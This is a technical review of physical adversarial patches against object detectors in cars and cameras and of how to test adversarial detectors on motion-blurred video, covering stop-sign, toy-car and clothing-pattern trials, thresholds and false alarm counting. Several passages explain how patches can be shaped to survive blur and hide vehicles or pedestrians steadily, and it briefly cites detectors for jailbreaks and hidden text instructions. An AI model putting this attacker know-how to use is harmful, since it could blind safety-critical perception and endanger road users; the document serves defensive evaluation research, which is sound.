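Overall false alarm rates don't show how often a detector raises false alarms on blurred frames. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether each object that a car is tracking has the parts it should have, such as wheels or limbs, and whether those parts move plausibly over time. Its reported false alarm rates are 1.78% for driving video and 2.98% for surveillance video, with detection rates of 99.5% for digital attacks and 93.9% for physical ones. If the 1.78% is a rate per frame and one frame in 20 is badly blurred, the rate on blurred frames could be as high as 36%, assuming sharp frames never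 caused an alarm. ADAV's 19% is compatible with anything from no alarms on blurred frames to an alarm on every one.

In the newest video tests, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended USAD to UCF-101 by comparing 40 frames of an attacked video with 40 clean frames showing the same kind of action. They measured false alarms by comparing clean clips with other clean clips, so these tests also don't show whether blur sets off an alarm, only whether ordinary variation does. And a car's camera has no clean clip of the same event to use as a reference.

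Separately from OMoBlur, Yu, Li and colleagues tested a defence called PhySense on driving datasets, in simulation and in real drives, and measured false alarms among other things. Tests like these could supply the missing false alarm rate for blurred frames if researchers sorted the benign frames by blur length. Such sorting can reveal large differences. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, which covers still images, the false alarm rate ranged from 6.7% on lightly compressed pictures to 87.2% on heavily compressed ones.

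## Physical trials with printed patches and moving objects

A printed patch is part of the scene, so the camera blurs it along with everything else. This has encouraged the hope that movement alone will protect vision systems. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists blur, viewing angle and distance among the conditions that can weaken an attack recorded by a camera. The survey also explains that attackers print visible patterns because printing and photographing lose detail, and a change of a few brightness levels may not survive both. However, a pattern strong enough to survive the camera might also get past a defence built for imperceptible changes.

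### Stop signs filmed from a passing car

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, were initially sceptical. An adversarial stop sign they had filmed earlier hardly affected the object detector, and they suspected that changes in size and angle were disrupting the pattern. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs that fooled a classifier on cropped images did not fool two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argues that a successful pattern would have to withstand changes in scale, angle, lighting and the position of the predicted box.

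Lu and colleagues then managed to make such patterns. They first altered a single photograph slightly so that Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign in it. Next they optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos, each taken as a camera approached a sign, and inserted them digitally into other videos. Finally, they printed three of the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and filmed it while driving past.

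They also tried two simple remedies. One shrank the image to half its resolution and then enlarged it again, and the other smoothed away fine detail. The table shows the number of images in which Faster R-CNN found the stop sign.

| Stop sign | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then shrunk and enlarged | Attacked, then smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to one photograph | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
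| Digital pattern 1 | 110 of 110 | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Digital pattern 2 | 110 of 110 | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 | 9 of 110 |
| Digital pattern 3 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Printed pattern 1 | 109 of 187 | 121 of 185 | 118 of 185 | 116 of 185 |
| Printed pattern 2 | 77 of 159 | 86 of 201 | 84 of 201 | 88 of 201 |
| Printed pattern 3 | 151 of 205 | 78 of 209 | 72 of 209 | 85 of 209 |

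Both remedies completely undid the small perturbations but did almost nothing against patterns that worked from many viewpoints. Lu and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation works by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which almost any processing disturbs, whereas a large one works because the network recognises it as a pattern, much as it recognises a real object. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

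The printed results are weaker evidence about the remedies than they appear to be. Faster R-CNN detected the first two printed signs about as often as an unaltered sign nearby, so those patterns had little effect for the remedies to undo. Only the third pattern clearly worked, cutting detection from 74% of frames to 37%. The unaltered sign was smaller than the printed ones, 20 inches across instead of 30, which probably made the patterns look less effective than they were.

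Even the third pattern's effect depended on the setting. Faster R-CNN detected a sign with a bright version of the pattern in only 1 of 35 frames against trees, compared with 29 of 35 for the unaltered sign. It detected the same altered sign in 22 of 24 frames when the sign was close to the camera and against the sky.

Halving the resolution roughly averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, much like a very short blur. A printed pattern that survived this may not survive a 10-pixel blur. Lu and colleagues filmed from a moving car but did not measure the blur in their frames.

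### Comparing outputs before and after a change

An adversarial detector can use image processing without having to repair the image. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, present VisionGuard, which works like Bahat and colleagues' flip test but uses other transformations. If $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are the class probabilities for an image and its transformed copy, the score is

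$$J(x,x') = \min\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g(x),g(x')),\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g(x'),g(x))\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on which set comes first, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and keeps the smaller value, $J$. It flags the image if $J$ exceeds a threshold.

For digital attacks, the transformation was light JPEG compression. VisionGuard's AUROCs ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 on ImageNet photographs, depending on the attack and its strength, and from 0.77 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

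Kantaros and colleagues put black and white stickers on stop, yield and speed-limit signs and collected 2,645 photographs of clean signs and 4,007 of stickered ones. JPEG compression, which had worked on digital attacks, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 with one traffic-sign classifier and 0.86 with another. Brightening the image instead gave 0.89 and 0.98, because it makes black stickers fade while the sign stays readable. Transforming the image therefore still helped detect physical attacks, but it took a different transformation. A defender would have to guess the type of attack or run several transformations on every frame, each of which could raise a false alarm.

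At the threshold chosen for the first classifier, VisionGuard caught 80% of stickered signs and flagged 19% of clean ones. Kantaros and colleagues also tested it on images with random noise. Its scores for noisy and clean images were almost indistinguishable, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55, and they conclude that dust on a lens would not cause false alarms. But the noise was so mild that it reduced the classifiers' accuracy by only about 1%, and the test left out the noisy images that the classifiers got wrong. The test also used VisionGuard's JPEG version, not the brightening version that works on stickers. Heavy blur would cause many more classification errors, and an image that the classifier can barely identify may well change label when brightened.

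In this study, Kantaros and colleagues came closest to testing a moving camera when they used every tenth frame of video that other researchers had recorded from a car. The car drove straight towards a stop sign at up to 20 miles per hour. With brightening and the same threshold as before, VisionGuard flagged all 42 attacked images and none of the 33 clean ones.

This result is much better than the one on the photographs, but the frames were probably easier. The classifier got all 33 clean frames right, compared with 83% of the clean photographs. The detector raised no false alarms, but with only 33 clean frames, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. That estimate also assumes the frames are independent, and frames from one drive are too alike for that.

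Driving straight ahead also causes little blur. At 20 miles per hour, with the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 300 pixels per second. It smears by 5 pixels in a 1/60-second exposure and by 0.3 pixels in a 1/1000-second exposure. VisionGuard's perfect score comes from real stickers filmed from a real car, but most of the frames were probably sharp.

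### Voting across an approach

A car's camera records the same sign many times as the car approaches, so an adversarial detector can combine its results across frames. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, filmed clean and stickered signs in daylight, starting about 15 metres away and moving closer over about 12 seconds. They ran VisionGuard on each frame and took a majority vote.

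When VisionGuard classified each frame separately, it passed 85% to 93% of clean frames, depending on the sign, and flagged 86% to 97% of attacked ones. With a vote over all the frames so far, it passed 93% to 100% of clean frames. The vote also raised detection to 98% or more on stop and speed-limit signs, but lowered it slightly on yield signs, from 86% to 83%.

Kaur and colleagues ran the same sticker test on two older detectors built for digital attacks. The first, Lee and colleagues' feature-distance score, passed 97% of clean frames and flagged 84% of attacked ones on stop signs, but only 62% and 34% on yield signs. The second reduces noise in the image and raises an alarm if the label changes. It caught 93% of stickered stop signs but only 34% of stickered speed-limit signs. Voting over all frames lowered the speed-limit figure to 11%, because a vote strengthens the majority answer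 and so makes a detector worse when it is wrong on most frames.

They also derived a condition under which voting is certain to help. If the adversarial detector is right on each frame with probability $p > 0.5$, and its errors are independent, the vote beats a single frame once the number of frames $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this requires 10 frames, and for $p = 0.6$ it requires 81. The paper's examples give half as many frames, which does not match its formula. Fewer frames may be enough in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

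Motion blur could violate both assumptions. A turn blurs many consecutive frames alike, so false alarms would come in long runs, which neither a vote nor Chai and colleagues' three-frame rule can suppress. Kaur and colleagues did not measure blur, and a person or vehicle steadily approaching a sign in daylight would produce little of it.

### Toy cars under motion blur

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports the only physical trial here that deliberately combines printed patches with motion blur. In its scenario, an attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from an overhead camera. The ARMOR method trains an object detector to withstand such patches but does not flag their presence, so it is not an adversarial detector.

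The training method blacks out everything outside the existing boxes around cars in the training images, so that the model learns from the cars and not their surroundings. It also pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars. The last stage adds back the original images, because a model trained only on blacked-out images tends to falsely detect cars throughout the background.

Wang, Lau and colleagues compared three versions of the object detector YOLOv3. The undefended version was trained on general aerial images of cars. The fine-tuned version had extra training on 780 images of the test street, and the third version used ARMOR on the same images. The attacker designed the patch against the undefended version, without knowing about the defence.

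Testing motion blur with real cars would have meant driving them fast in a small area, which the researchers considered unsafe, so they used three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors. The table gives each version's average confidence in the cars actually present. The usual confidence cut-off for keeping a box is 0.5.

| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
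| Real cars, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The patch still worked under blur. It cut the undefended model's confidence from 0.92 to 0.11 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.95 to 0.23, and both models would usually have missed the car. ARMOR's confidence fell only from 0.65 to 0.59.

The trial used only three toy cars, which is a tiny sample however many frames the camera took of them. If each car counts as one independent measurement, the spread of the scores gives a rough standard error for each result. The fine-tuned model's fall of 0.72 is more than three times its standard error, and the undefended model's fall of 0.81 is more than four times. ARMOR's advantage over the fine-tuned model under attack is 0.36, only about 1.2 times its standard error. So the trial is fairly good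 evidence that a patch can still work under motion blur, but much weaker evidence that ARMOR helps against such a patch.

The toy cars were also not tested standing still. They differ from real cars in size, surroundings and surface, so comparing the real and toy rows does not isolate the effect of blur. For instance, the patch lowered the fine-tuned model's confidence by 0.58 on real cars and by 0.72 on blurred toys, but this difference doesn't show that blur strengthened the attack.

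Toys can blur more than real cars, relative to their size. A 7-centimetre toy moving at 1 metre per second travels about a quarter of its own length in a 1/60-second exposure. A real car 4.5 metres long would have to travel at about 230 kilometres per hour to blur as much. The study reports neither the toys' speed nor the exposure time, so the blur may have been harsher or milder than on a real street.

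ARMOR did clearly worse than the other versions on blurred cars without a patch, at 0.65 against 0.92 and 0.95. Wang, Lau and colleagues suspect a side effect of the training. A model that relies heavily on the car's appearance is affected more when blur changes that appearance, and none of the training cars were blurred. The average of 0.65 is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, but the scores varied widely, and if they followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten would fall below the cut-off. For a traffic camera that is rarely attacked, missing that many ordinary cars could be a worse problem than the patch. Adding blurred cars to the training images, as Sayed and Brostow did, might help, but Wang, Lau and colleagues did not try it.

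ARMOR's own confidence would also be a poor basis for an alarm, since it barely changes with a patch (0.65 without one, 0.59 with one). Comparing it with the confidence of an ordinary fine-tuned model might be more useful. On blurred toys, ARMOR was 0.30 less confident than the fine-tuned model when there was no patch and 0.36 more confident when there was one. An adversarial detector could run both models and flag a car that only ARMOR finds. Nobody has tested this on blurred video, and it would double the computation.

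The same study also tested other defences against patches, though only with digital patches on sharp street images. SHIELD, which uses JPEG compression, helped against patches of random pixels but hardly at all against the attacker's patch, which is smoother and so loses little when compressed. PAD, which looks for patches and covers them, is closer to an adversarial detector. In one example with two patched cars, PAD found and covered only one patch, and the object detector still missed that car. No existing defence raised average confidence above 0.48 against the attacker's patch, compared with 0.73 for ARMOR.

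Wang, Lau and colleagues also used images from a drone whose camera moved and shook as it flew over a car park. Digital patches cut the undefended model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.04, the fine-tuned model's from 0.94 to 0.55, and ARMOR's from 0.90 to 0.73. Like Mu's patches, these were added after the images were captured, so camera motion did not blur them.

### Patches on people who walk and run

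Clothing moves in more complicated ways than a car roof because it bends with the wearer and turns away from the camera. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) accounted for this movement when optimising a clothing pattern to hide pedestrians. They compared their pattern with 14 earlier ones on animated pedestrians in computer reconstructions of real driving scenes.

The success rates below show how often some of the patterns hid a pedestrian from the object detector. FABAttack is a 2025 pattern designed for motion blur, and CAP was the best of the earlier patterns overall.

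| Pattern | Walking | Running | Switching between walking and running | Average of five movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionPatch | 77.3% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| CAP | 59.6% | 61.0% | 75.9% | 65.0% |
| FABAttack | 55.0% | 54.6% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 35.4% | 38.0% | 48.0% | 39.6% |

Designing for movement helped. When Wang, Long and colleagues left pedestrian movement out of the optimisation, the pattern's success rate in one of their main tests fell from 85% to 60%. But the older patterns did not generally get weaker at higher speed. Twelve of the 15 patterns worked slightly better on running pedestrians than on walking ones, and the other three lost less than half a percentage point.

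This is evidence that such attacks survive changes of pose and position, but not that they survive blur. The simulation draws each pedestrian in a single pose per frame, whereas a real camera would average many poses over the exposure. The test therefore contained little of the blur that FABAttack was designed for, which could also be why it did not come out ahead.

The researchers also filmed a real person walking in clothes printed with the patterns. By day, the object detector YOLOv5s found the person in 7.5% of frames with MotionPatch and in more than 20% with every other pattern. At night, it found the person in 25.4% of frames with MotionPatch and 55.7% with the next most effective pattern. Longer exposures at night may have blurred the pattern, but darkness also reduces its contrast and adds noise, and the trial did not separate these effects. Walking itself causes little blur. With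 the camera from the stop-sign example, a person 10 metres away who crosses the view at 1.4 metres per second is about 55 pixels wide and smears by less than 3 pixels in a 1/60-second exposure.

MotionPatch poses a further problem for temporal-consistency checks. Its optimisation penalises differences in the object detector's confidence between neighbouring frames, so the pattern tends to hide the pedestrian steadily, without the flicker these checks rely on. The toy-car trial may have produced more flicker. The undefended model's scores on blurred, patched cars averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is only possible if it missed the car most of the time and occasionally found it with high confidence.

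### How much blur it takes to remove a patch

Whether blur removes a pattern depends mainly on how coarse the pattern is. For smooth stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels, at right angles to the movement, a blur of length $L$ leaves this share of their contrast:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi L/P)}{\pi L/P}\right|$$

A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 23 centimetres during a 1/60-second exposure. Seen from a fixed camera overhead, stripes across its roof keep 92% of their contrast if they repeat every metre, 27% if they repeat every 30 centimetres, and about 11% if they repeat every 10 centimetres. An attacker who expects movement can therefore use broad shapes or run the stripes along the direction of travel.

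Attackers often choose broad shapes even when they are not planning for motion blur. The patches in the ARMOR study were smooth so that a low-resolution camera would still record them. Their optimisation allowed for changes in size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but apparently not for motion blur. The patches still worked on the moving toys.

Defenders therefore cannot generally rely on movement to neutralise physical attacks, although there is some reason to think it can help. Two of the three printed stop signs that Lu and colleagues filmed hardly worked as physical attacks, and a fine pattern on a fast car may well fail. But the best direct evidence, from the toy cars, suggests that attacks can survive movement, and a blur long enough to erase a broad patch might also hide the object that carries it.

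Patches that an adversarial detector misses in blurred frames may be harmful. In the toy-car trial, the two ordinary models still mostly failed to detect the patched cars.

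## How to test a detector on blurred video

To test whether an adversarial detector works on video from a moving camera, researchers need four groups of frames: sharp benign, blurred benign, sharp attacked and blurred attacked. Most published tests use only the two sharp groups.

### Four groups of frames

The tester runs the adversarial detector on all four groups at the same threshold and records the share of frames it flags in each. Blur is causing false alarms if the detector flags a larger share of blurred benign frames than sharp benign ones, and missed attacks if it flags a smaller share of blurred attacked frames than sharp attacked ones. If the detector's scores still separate blurred attacked frames from blurred benign ones, a different threshold could help.

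A test in which the benign frames are sharp and the attacked ones are blurred is nearly worthless, because a program that only detects blur would get a perfect score. *AD²* has this weakness for its acoustic attack, but its simulator could be used to add benign frames with the blur of a turning camera. Each blurred frame has to be labelled by what caused the blur, because a pothole and an acoustic attack on the image stabiliser can produce the same picture.

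An invented example shows how much information a single figure can leave out. Suppose two adversarial detectors, A and B, produce normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Without blur, both average 0 for benign frames and 4 for attacked ones. Blur raises all of A's scores by 3. It lowers B's averages to −2 for benign frames and 1 for attacked ones, as might happen with a score based on fine detail. Both detectors use a threshold of 2.33, which 1% of sharp benign frames exceed. Half the test frames are attacked, and 10% of both the attacked and the benign frames are blurred.

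| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp benign frames flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Blurred benign frames flagged | 75% | almost 0% |
| Sharp attacked frames flagged | 95% | 95% |
| Blurred attacked frames flagged | almost 100% | 9% |
| Accuracy on all frames | 94% | 93% |
| AUROC on all frames | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A and B are both useless in a turn, because A flags most benign frames and B misses most attacks. The last two rows don't show this, and going by them the two detectors are about equally good. The AUROC on blurred frames alone wouldn't show either problem, since it ignores the threshold and is above 0.98 for both.

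### What belongs in each group

The sharp and blurred groups should show the same scenes, or a difference in scenery could look like an effect of blur. The tester must also add a digital attack after the blur, but a printed patch before it.

Blur can make many otherwise successful patches fail, so a detection rate that combines failed and successful attacks is hard to interpret. *Feature Squeezing* counts failed attacks, successful attacks and legitimate images separately. Flagging a failed attack is still useful because it can reveal an attacker early, whereas an alarm on a legitimate image is always unwanted. The tester should report separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks, with the number of frames used for each.

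Blurring only the attacks that succeed on sharp frames saves work but excludes attacks that need blur to succeed. *TPatch* (2024), for example, describes a patch that misleads a model only when a particular kind of blur triggers it.

Testers have to decide whether the benign group should include blurred frames that the object detector gets wrong. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection have faced the same choice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes "full-spectrum" tests, which count an image as normal if it shows a familiar kind of object, even if its style or quality has changed. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes an alternative called failure detection, which counts a changed image as normal only if the model classifies it correctly, so that an out-of-distribution detector isn't penalised for rejecting an image the model would have got wrong.

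The full-spectrum rule suits a tampering alarm better, because failure detection would leave out much of the heaviest blur and make the false alarm rate look lower than it is.

The attacked groups must also include videos with attacks designed to evade the adversarial detector. In *A Few Large Shifts*, such attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 77% to 79% of images at a 5% false alarm rate.

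### Fixing the threshold

The tester should choose the threshold before seeing any of the blurred test frames, and can do so with benign frames alone. *Feature Squeezing* set its threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceeded it. *A Few Large Shifts* gives an exact rule. Sort the scores of $n$ benign calibration images from lowest to highest and use score number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

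as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the intended false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 images and an $\alpha$ of 1%, this is the 991st score. If a new benign image is interchangeable with the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the order. Only ten of those places are above the 991st score, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 1%.

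The rule needs at least 99 calibration images for a 1% false-alarm rate. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the program never raises an alarm. At 30 frames a second, a rate of one false alarm per hour would need at least 107,999 calibration frames, or about an hour of video. In practice it would take far more video, because consecutive frames are too alike to meet the rule's assumption.

The actual false alarm rate differs from the intended one even when nothing about the images changes. In *A Few Large Shifts*, thresholds set for a 5% rate on random samples of 100 images gave an average rate of 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points. *PASA* (2024) also notes this difference for adversarial detectors in general and reports the rates measured on test images alongside the intended ones.

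Changes in the benign images can do much more damage. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors for language models, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on different benign data. *A Few Large Shifts* measured this for images. Its adversarial detector tries to reconstruct the features of earlier network layers from those of the last layer, and checks how much slight changes to the image affect the output. The researchers set a threshold for 5% false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images, applied it to altered benign images, and then set a new threshold for each kind of alteration.

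| Alteration | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The small effect of Gaussian blur is encouraging, but the table does not include motion blur and covers only one strength of each alteration. In a separate test with random noise, which excluded images whose label changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% at noise levels of 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale but reached 17.5% at 32. Testing at only one of these levels could have suggested either that noise causes few false alarms or that it causes many.

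Setting a new threshold brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% in every case. The study does not report how many attacks the detector still caught afterwards, and other work suggests this can vary widely. Zhou and colleagues reset their threshold on new photographs and still detected over 99% of attacked windows. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested programs that look for malicious instructions hidden in text. When the researcher reset one program's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on new kinds of harmless document, the program missed 98.3% of attacks in one collection and 99.3% in another. The harmless documents scored so high that the researcher had to raise the threshold to its maximum.

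Results on blurred video should therefore cover all four groups at both the original threshold and a threshold reset on blurred benign frames. The reset and the final count should use frames from different videos.

In the invented example, raising A's threshold to 5.33 cuts its false alarm rate on blurred frames to 1%. A would still catch 95% of attacks on blurred frames, but only 9% of attacks on sharp ones. Lowering B's threshold to 0.33 raises its detection rate on blurred frames from 9% to 75%, but B would then flag 37% of sharp benign frames. Both detectors therefore need a separate threshold for blurred frames, which requires a reliable way to measure blur.

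A defender who wants a single threshold can calibrate it on a mixture of conditions. *A Few Large Shifts* tested this in a further experiment, which could not run on a live camera because it compared each altered image with its original. A threshold set only on noisy images caught 80% of attacks but flagged 66% of cropped images. A threshold set only on cropped images caught 96% of attacks but flagged 22% of noisy images. Calibrating on cropped, flipped and noisy images together caught 88% of attacks and kept false alarms between 4% and 6% on each kind of image. For a car, the mixture would need to include turns, potholes and poor light.

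### False alarms in an hour of driving

A false alarm rate of a few per cent sounds low until one counts the frames. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames. Suppose a tenth of them are blurred and the false alarm rate is 1% on sharp frames and 20% on blurred ones. The number of false alarms is then about

$$97{,}200 \times 0.01 + 10{,}800 \times 0.20 = 972 + 2{,}160 = 3{,}132$$

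or nearly one a second. Blurred frames make up a tenth of the video but cause more than two thirds of the false alarms.

Now suppose that one frame in a thousand is attacked, which is 108 frames, and that the adversarial detector catches 95% of them. It raises about 103 correct alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{103}{103 + 3{,}132} \approx 3\%$$

If no frames were blurred and the false alarm rate were 1% throughout, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to about 9%. For half of all alarms to be real, the overall false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

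Accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector when attacks are rare. The detector in the example is right on 97% of frames, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%. *Feature Squeezing* gave this as a reason not to choose a threshold by accuracy, since most inputs in real use are benign.

A safety monitor for self-driving cars shows the same effect on real driving data. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a car's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. With one driving system, the program had an AUROC of 0.90. About 8% of the plans were dangerous, and at the threshold that found 70% of them, only 37% of the alarms were correct. If only one plan in a thousand had been dangerous, the same error rates would have made fewer than 1% of the alarms correct.

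### Why voting helps less than it seems

An obvious remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the chance that at least three of five independent frames are flagged is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

If errors were independent between frames, a majority vote over five frames would cut a 20% false alarm rate to about 6%. But five consecutive frames cover only a sixth of a second, and if the car is turning, they all have much the same blur. In the extreme case, the program flags all five or none, and the vote leaves the rate at 20%. If half of all five-frame groups behaved like this and errors in the rest were independent, the rate would be about 13%.

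Voting can also be disappointing when the frames are independent. Suppose the 10,800 blurred frames in the example come from 120 turns of three seconds each. A turn contains 18 separate groups of five frames, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a turn is

$$1 - (1-0.058)^{18} \approx 66\%$$

and about 79 of the 120 turns would still set off an alarm. If the program instead flagged every frame in a fifth of the turns and none in the others, only 24 turns would set off an alarm, with or without a vote. The false alarm rate per frame is 20% in both cases, so it does not determine how often the driver is disturbed.

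Voting also has drawbacks. The car has to wait for at least three frames, and an attacker who alters no more than two frames in any five will never trigger the alarm. The tester should publish the exact rule as well. As printed, Li and Velipasalar's formula for their multi-frame alarm multiplies together +1 for each suspicious frame and −1 for each unsuspicious one. One suspicious frame and two unsuspicious ones would therefore raise an alarm, because the two minus signs cancel. They presumably meant that every frame had to be suspicious.

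### Counting events and splitting by video

It is better to count alarms per event. The tester can treat all alarms during one turn, or within a few seconds of each other, as a single event and report false events per hour of driving. An attack is also an event, which might last from when a patch comes into view until the car has passed it. For each attack, the useful results are whether the detector raised an alarm in time and how long it took.

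There are far fewer events than frames, so counting events gives a larger and more accurate estimate of uncertainty. If blur affects each turn as a whole, a false alarm rate of 20% measured on 120 turns has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Treating the 10,800 frames as independent would give 0.4 points, about a tenth of the correct figure. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once an hour, a tester needs about three hours of video without any. If the claim is about blurred video and a tenth of driving is blurred, the tester needs about 30 hours of driving.

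*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* accounts for the similarity between frames in a scene by resampling whole scenes. The researchers drew scenes at random from the 150 in their test, allowing repeats, and recalculated every result. They did this 2,000 times to see how much the results varied. The share of alarms that were correct, 37%, had a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 57%. Resampling individual frames would probably have given a much narrower and misleading interval.

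Frames from the same video look alike, so a test can be misleading if some are in the training data and others are in the test data. The detector may recognise the street rather than detect the attack. The tester should assign whole videos to training, calibration or testing, and keep the sharp, blurred and attacked versions of a scene together. *AD²* did something similar by testing on a separate route. Splitting by camera as well would show whether the results carry over to another lens and sensor.

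### Choosing the blur

Many studies describe synthetic blur only by a severity from 1 to 5. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, show that the same number means different things in different software. They applied two sets of degradations to COCO photographs, one in the style of ImageNet-C and one from ARNIQA, a program that rates image quality. They measured how much each degraded image differed from its original.

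One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{e}$$

where $e$ is the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of the two images. A higher PSNR means less damage. Another measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a higher value means more damage. The results for motion blur were:

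| Severity | PSNR, ImageNet-C style | PSNR, ARNIQA | LPIPS, ImageNet-C style | LPIPS, ARNIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 32.4 | 0.286 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 0.364 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 25.8 | 0.424 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 23.8 | 0.458 | 0.302 |

ARNIQA's severity 1 leaves the image practically unchanged. At severity 3, the typical pixel difference is about 10 brightness levels with ARNIQA and about 25 with the ImageNet-C style. ARNIQA's strongest motion blur degrades the image as much, measured by PSNR, as the mildest ImageNet-C-style motion blur. A detector could therefore pass at all five ARNIQA severities and fail at severity 2 in the ImageNet-C style.

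The measures do not fully agree. ARNIQA's severity 5 falls between severities 2 and 3 of the ImageNet-C-style set by LPIPS. ARNIQA's strongest blur appears four times as damaging as the other set's strongest by a third measure, structural similarity, which contradicts both PSNR and LPIPS. The structural similarity figures for the two sets are probably on different scales, because they also differ more than tenfold for Gaussian blurs with almost the same PSNR.

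All three measures require an undamaged copy of the image, so testers cannot use them on real blurred footage, as Becker and colleagues point out. They also depend on the scene, since even a long blur hardly changes a picture of a blank wall. Blur length avoids both problems. A tester can calculate it for a distant scene from the camera's rotation speed and exposure time, and it means the same thing for synthetic and real blur.

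The tester should give the blur length in pixels at the frame size the model receives. If the software shrinks a frame from 1,280 to 640 pixels wide, a 10-pixel blur becomes a 5-pixel one. A sensible series might be 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 pixels in several directions, and the tester should report the false alarm and detection rates at each length. Becker and colleagues also recommend naming the software and stating the order of any combined degradations. For a camera at dusk, that order is blur, then sensor noise, then any digital attack.

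Real driving can show which blur strengths in the series matter most. *TPatch* matched its simulated blur to images recorded while driving at 40 to 60 kilometres per hour in low light. The blur was radial, spreading outwards from a central point as it does when a car drives straight ahead. At the matched strength, it never triggered the patch by accident in a test on 500 images. At five times that strength, which the paper equates to 200 to 300 kilometres per hour, it did so 5.2% of the time.

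For adversarial detectors that compare frames, the blur must also be consistent over time. A suitable starting point is *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* by Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021). They applied 12 corruptions at five severities to two large video collections, Kinetics and SSV2, and generated the motion blur from consecutive frames so that it follows the movement in the video. Other corruptions imitate compression, lost data and changes in frame rate, which could also disturb a temporal-consistency check.

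In tests without attacks or adversarial detectors, motion blur lowered the accuracy of action-recognition models by 11 to 22 percentage points on Kinetics and by 15 to 28 points on SSV2, where recognising an action depends more on movement. The larger drop on SSV2 hints that blur may be especially harmful to programs that rely on changes between frames.

Training on one corruption did little to improve accuracy on the others. In a smaller experiment with 40 kinds of action, training on motion blur raised accuracy on blurred videos from 71.8% to 75.7%. But it lowered accuracy on clean videos from 78.9% to 71.3%, and on videos with shot noise (random variation in the light reaching a sensor) from 57.4% to 50.9%. Tests of an adversarial detector trained to tolerate blur should therefore include other natural shifts too.

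A tester could turn the benchmark of Yi and colleagues into a four-group test by adding attacks to its clean and blurred videos, but would also need real footage. OMoBlur and BOCCHI provide real scenes with marked blurred regions. A tester could add digital attacks to these scenes, but a printed patch has to be in front of the camera during recording. The most direct test would repeatedly drive the same turn, with the patch in place on some runs and a harmless poster of the same size on others, while logging the exposure time and the camera's rotation. Runs at noon and at dusk would provide short and long blurs, and extra noon runs with darkened, noisier images would help separate the effect of blur from that of poor light.
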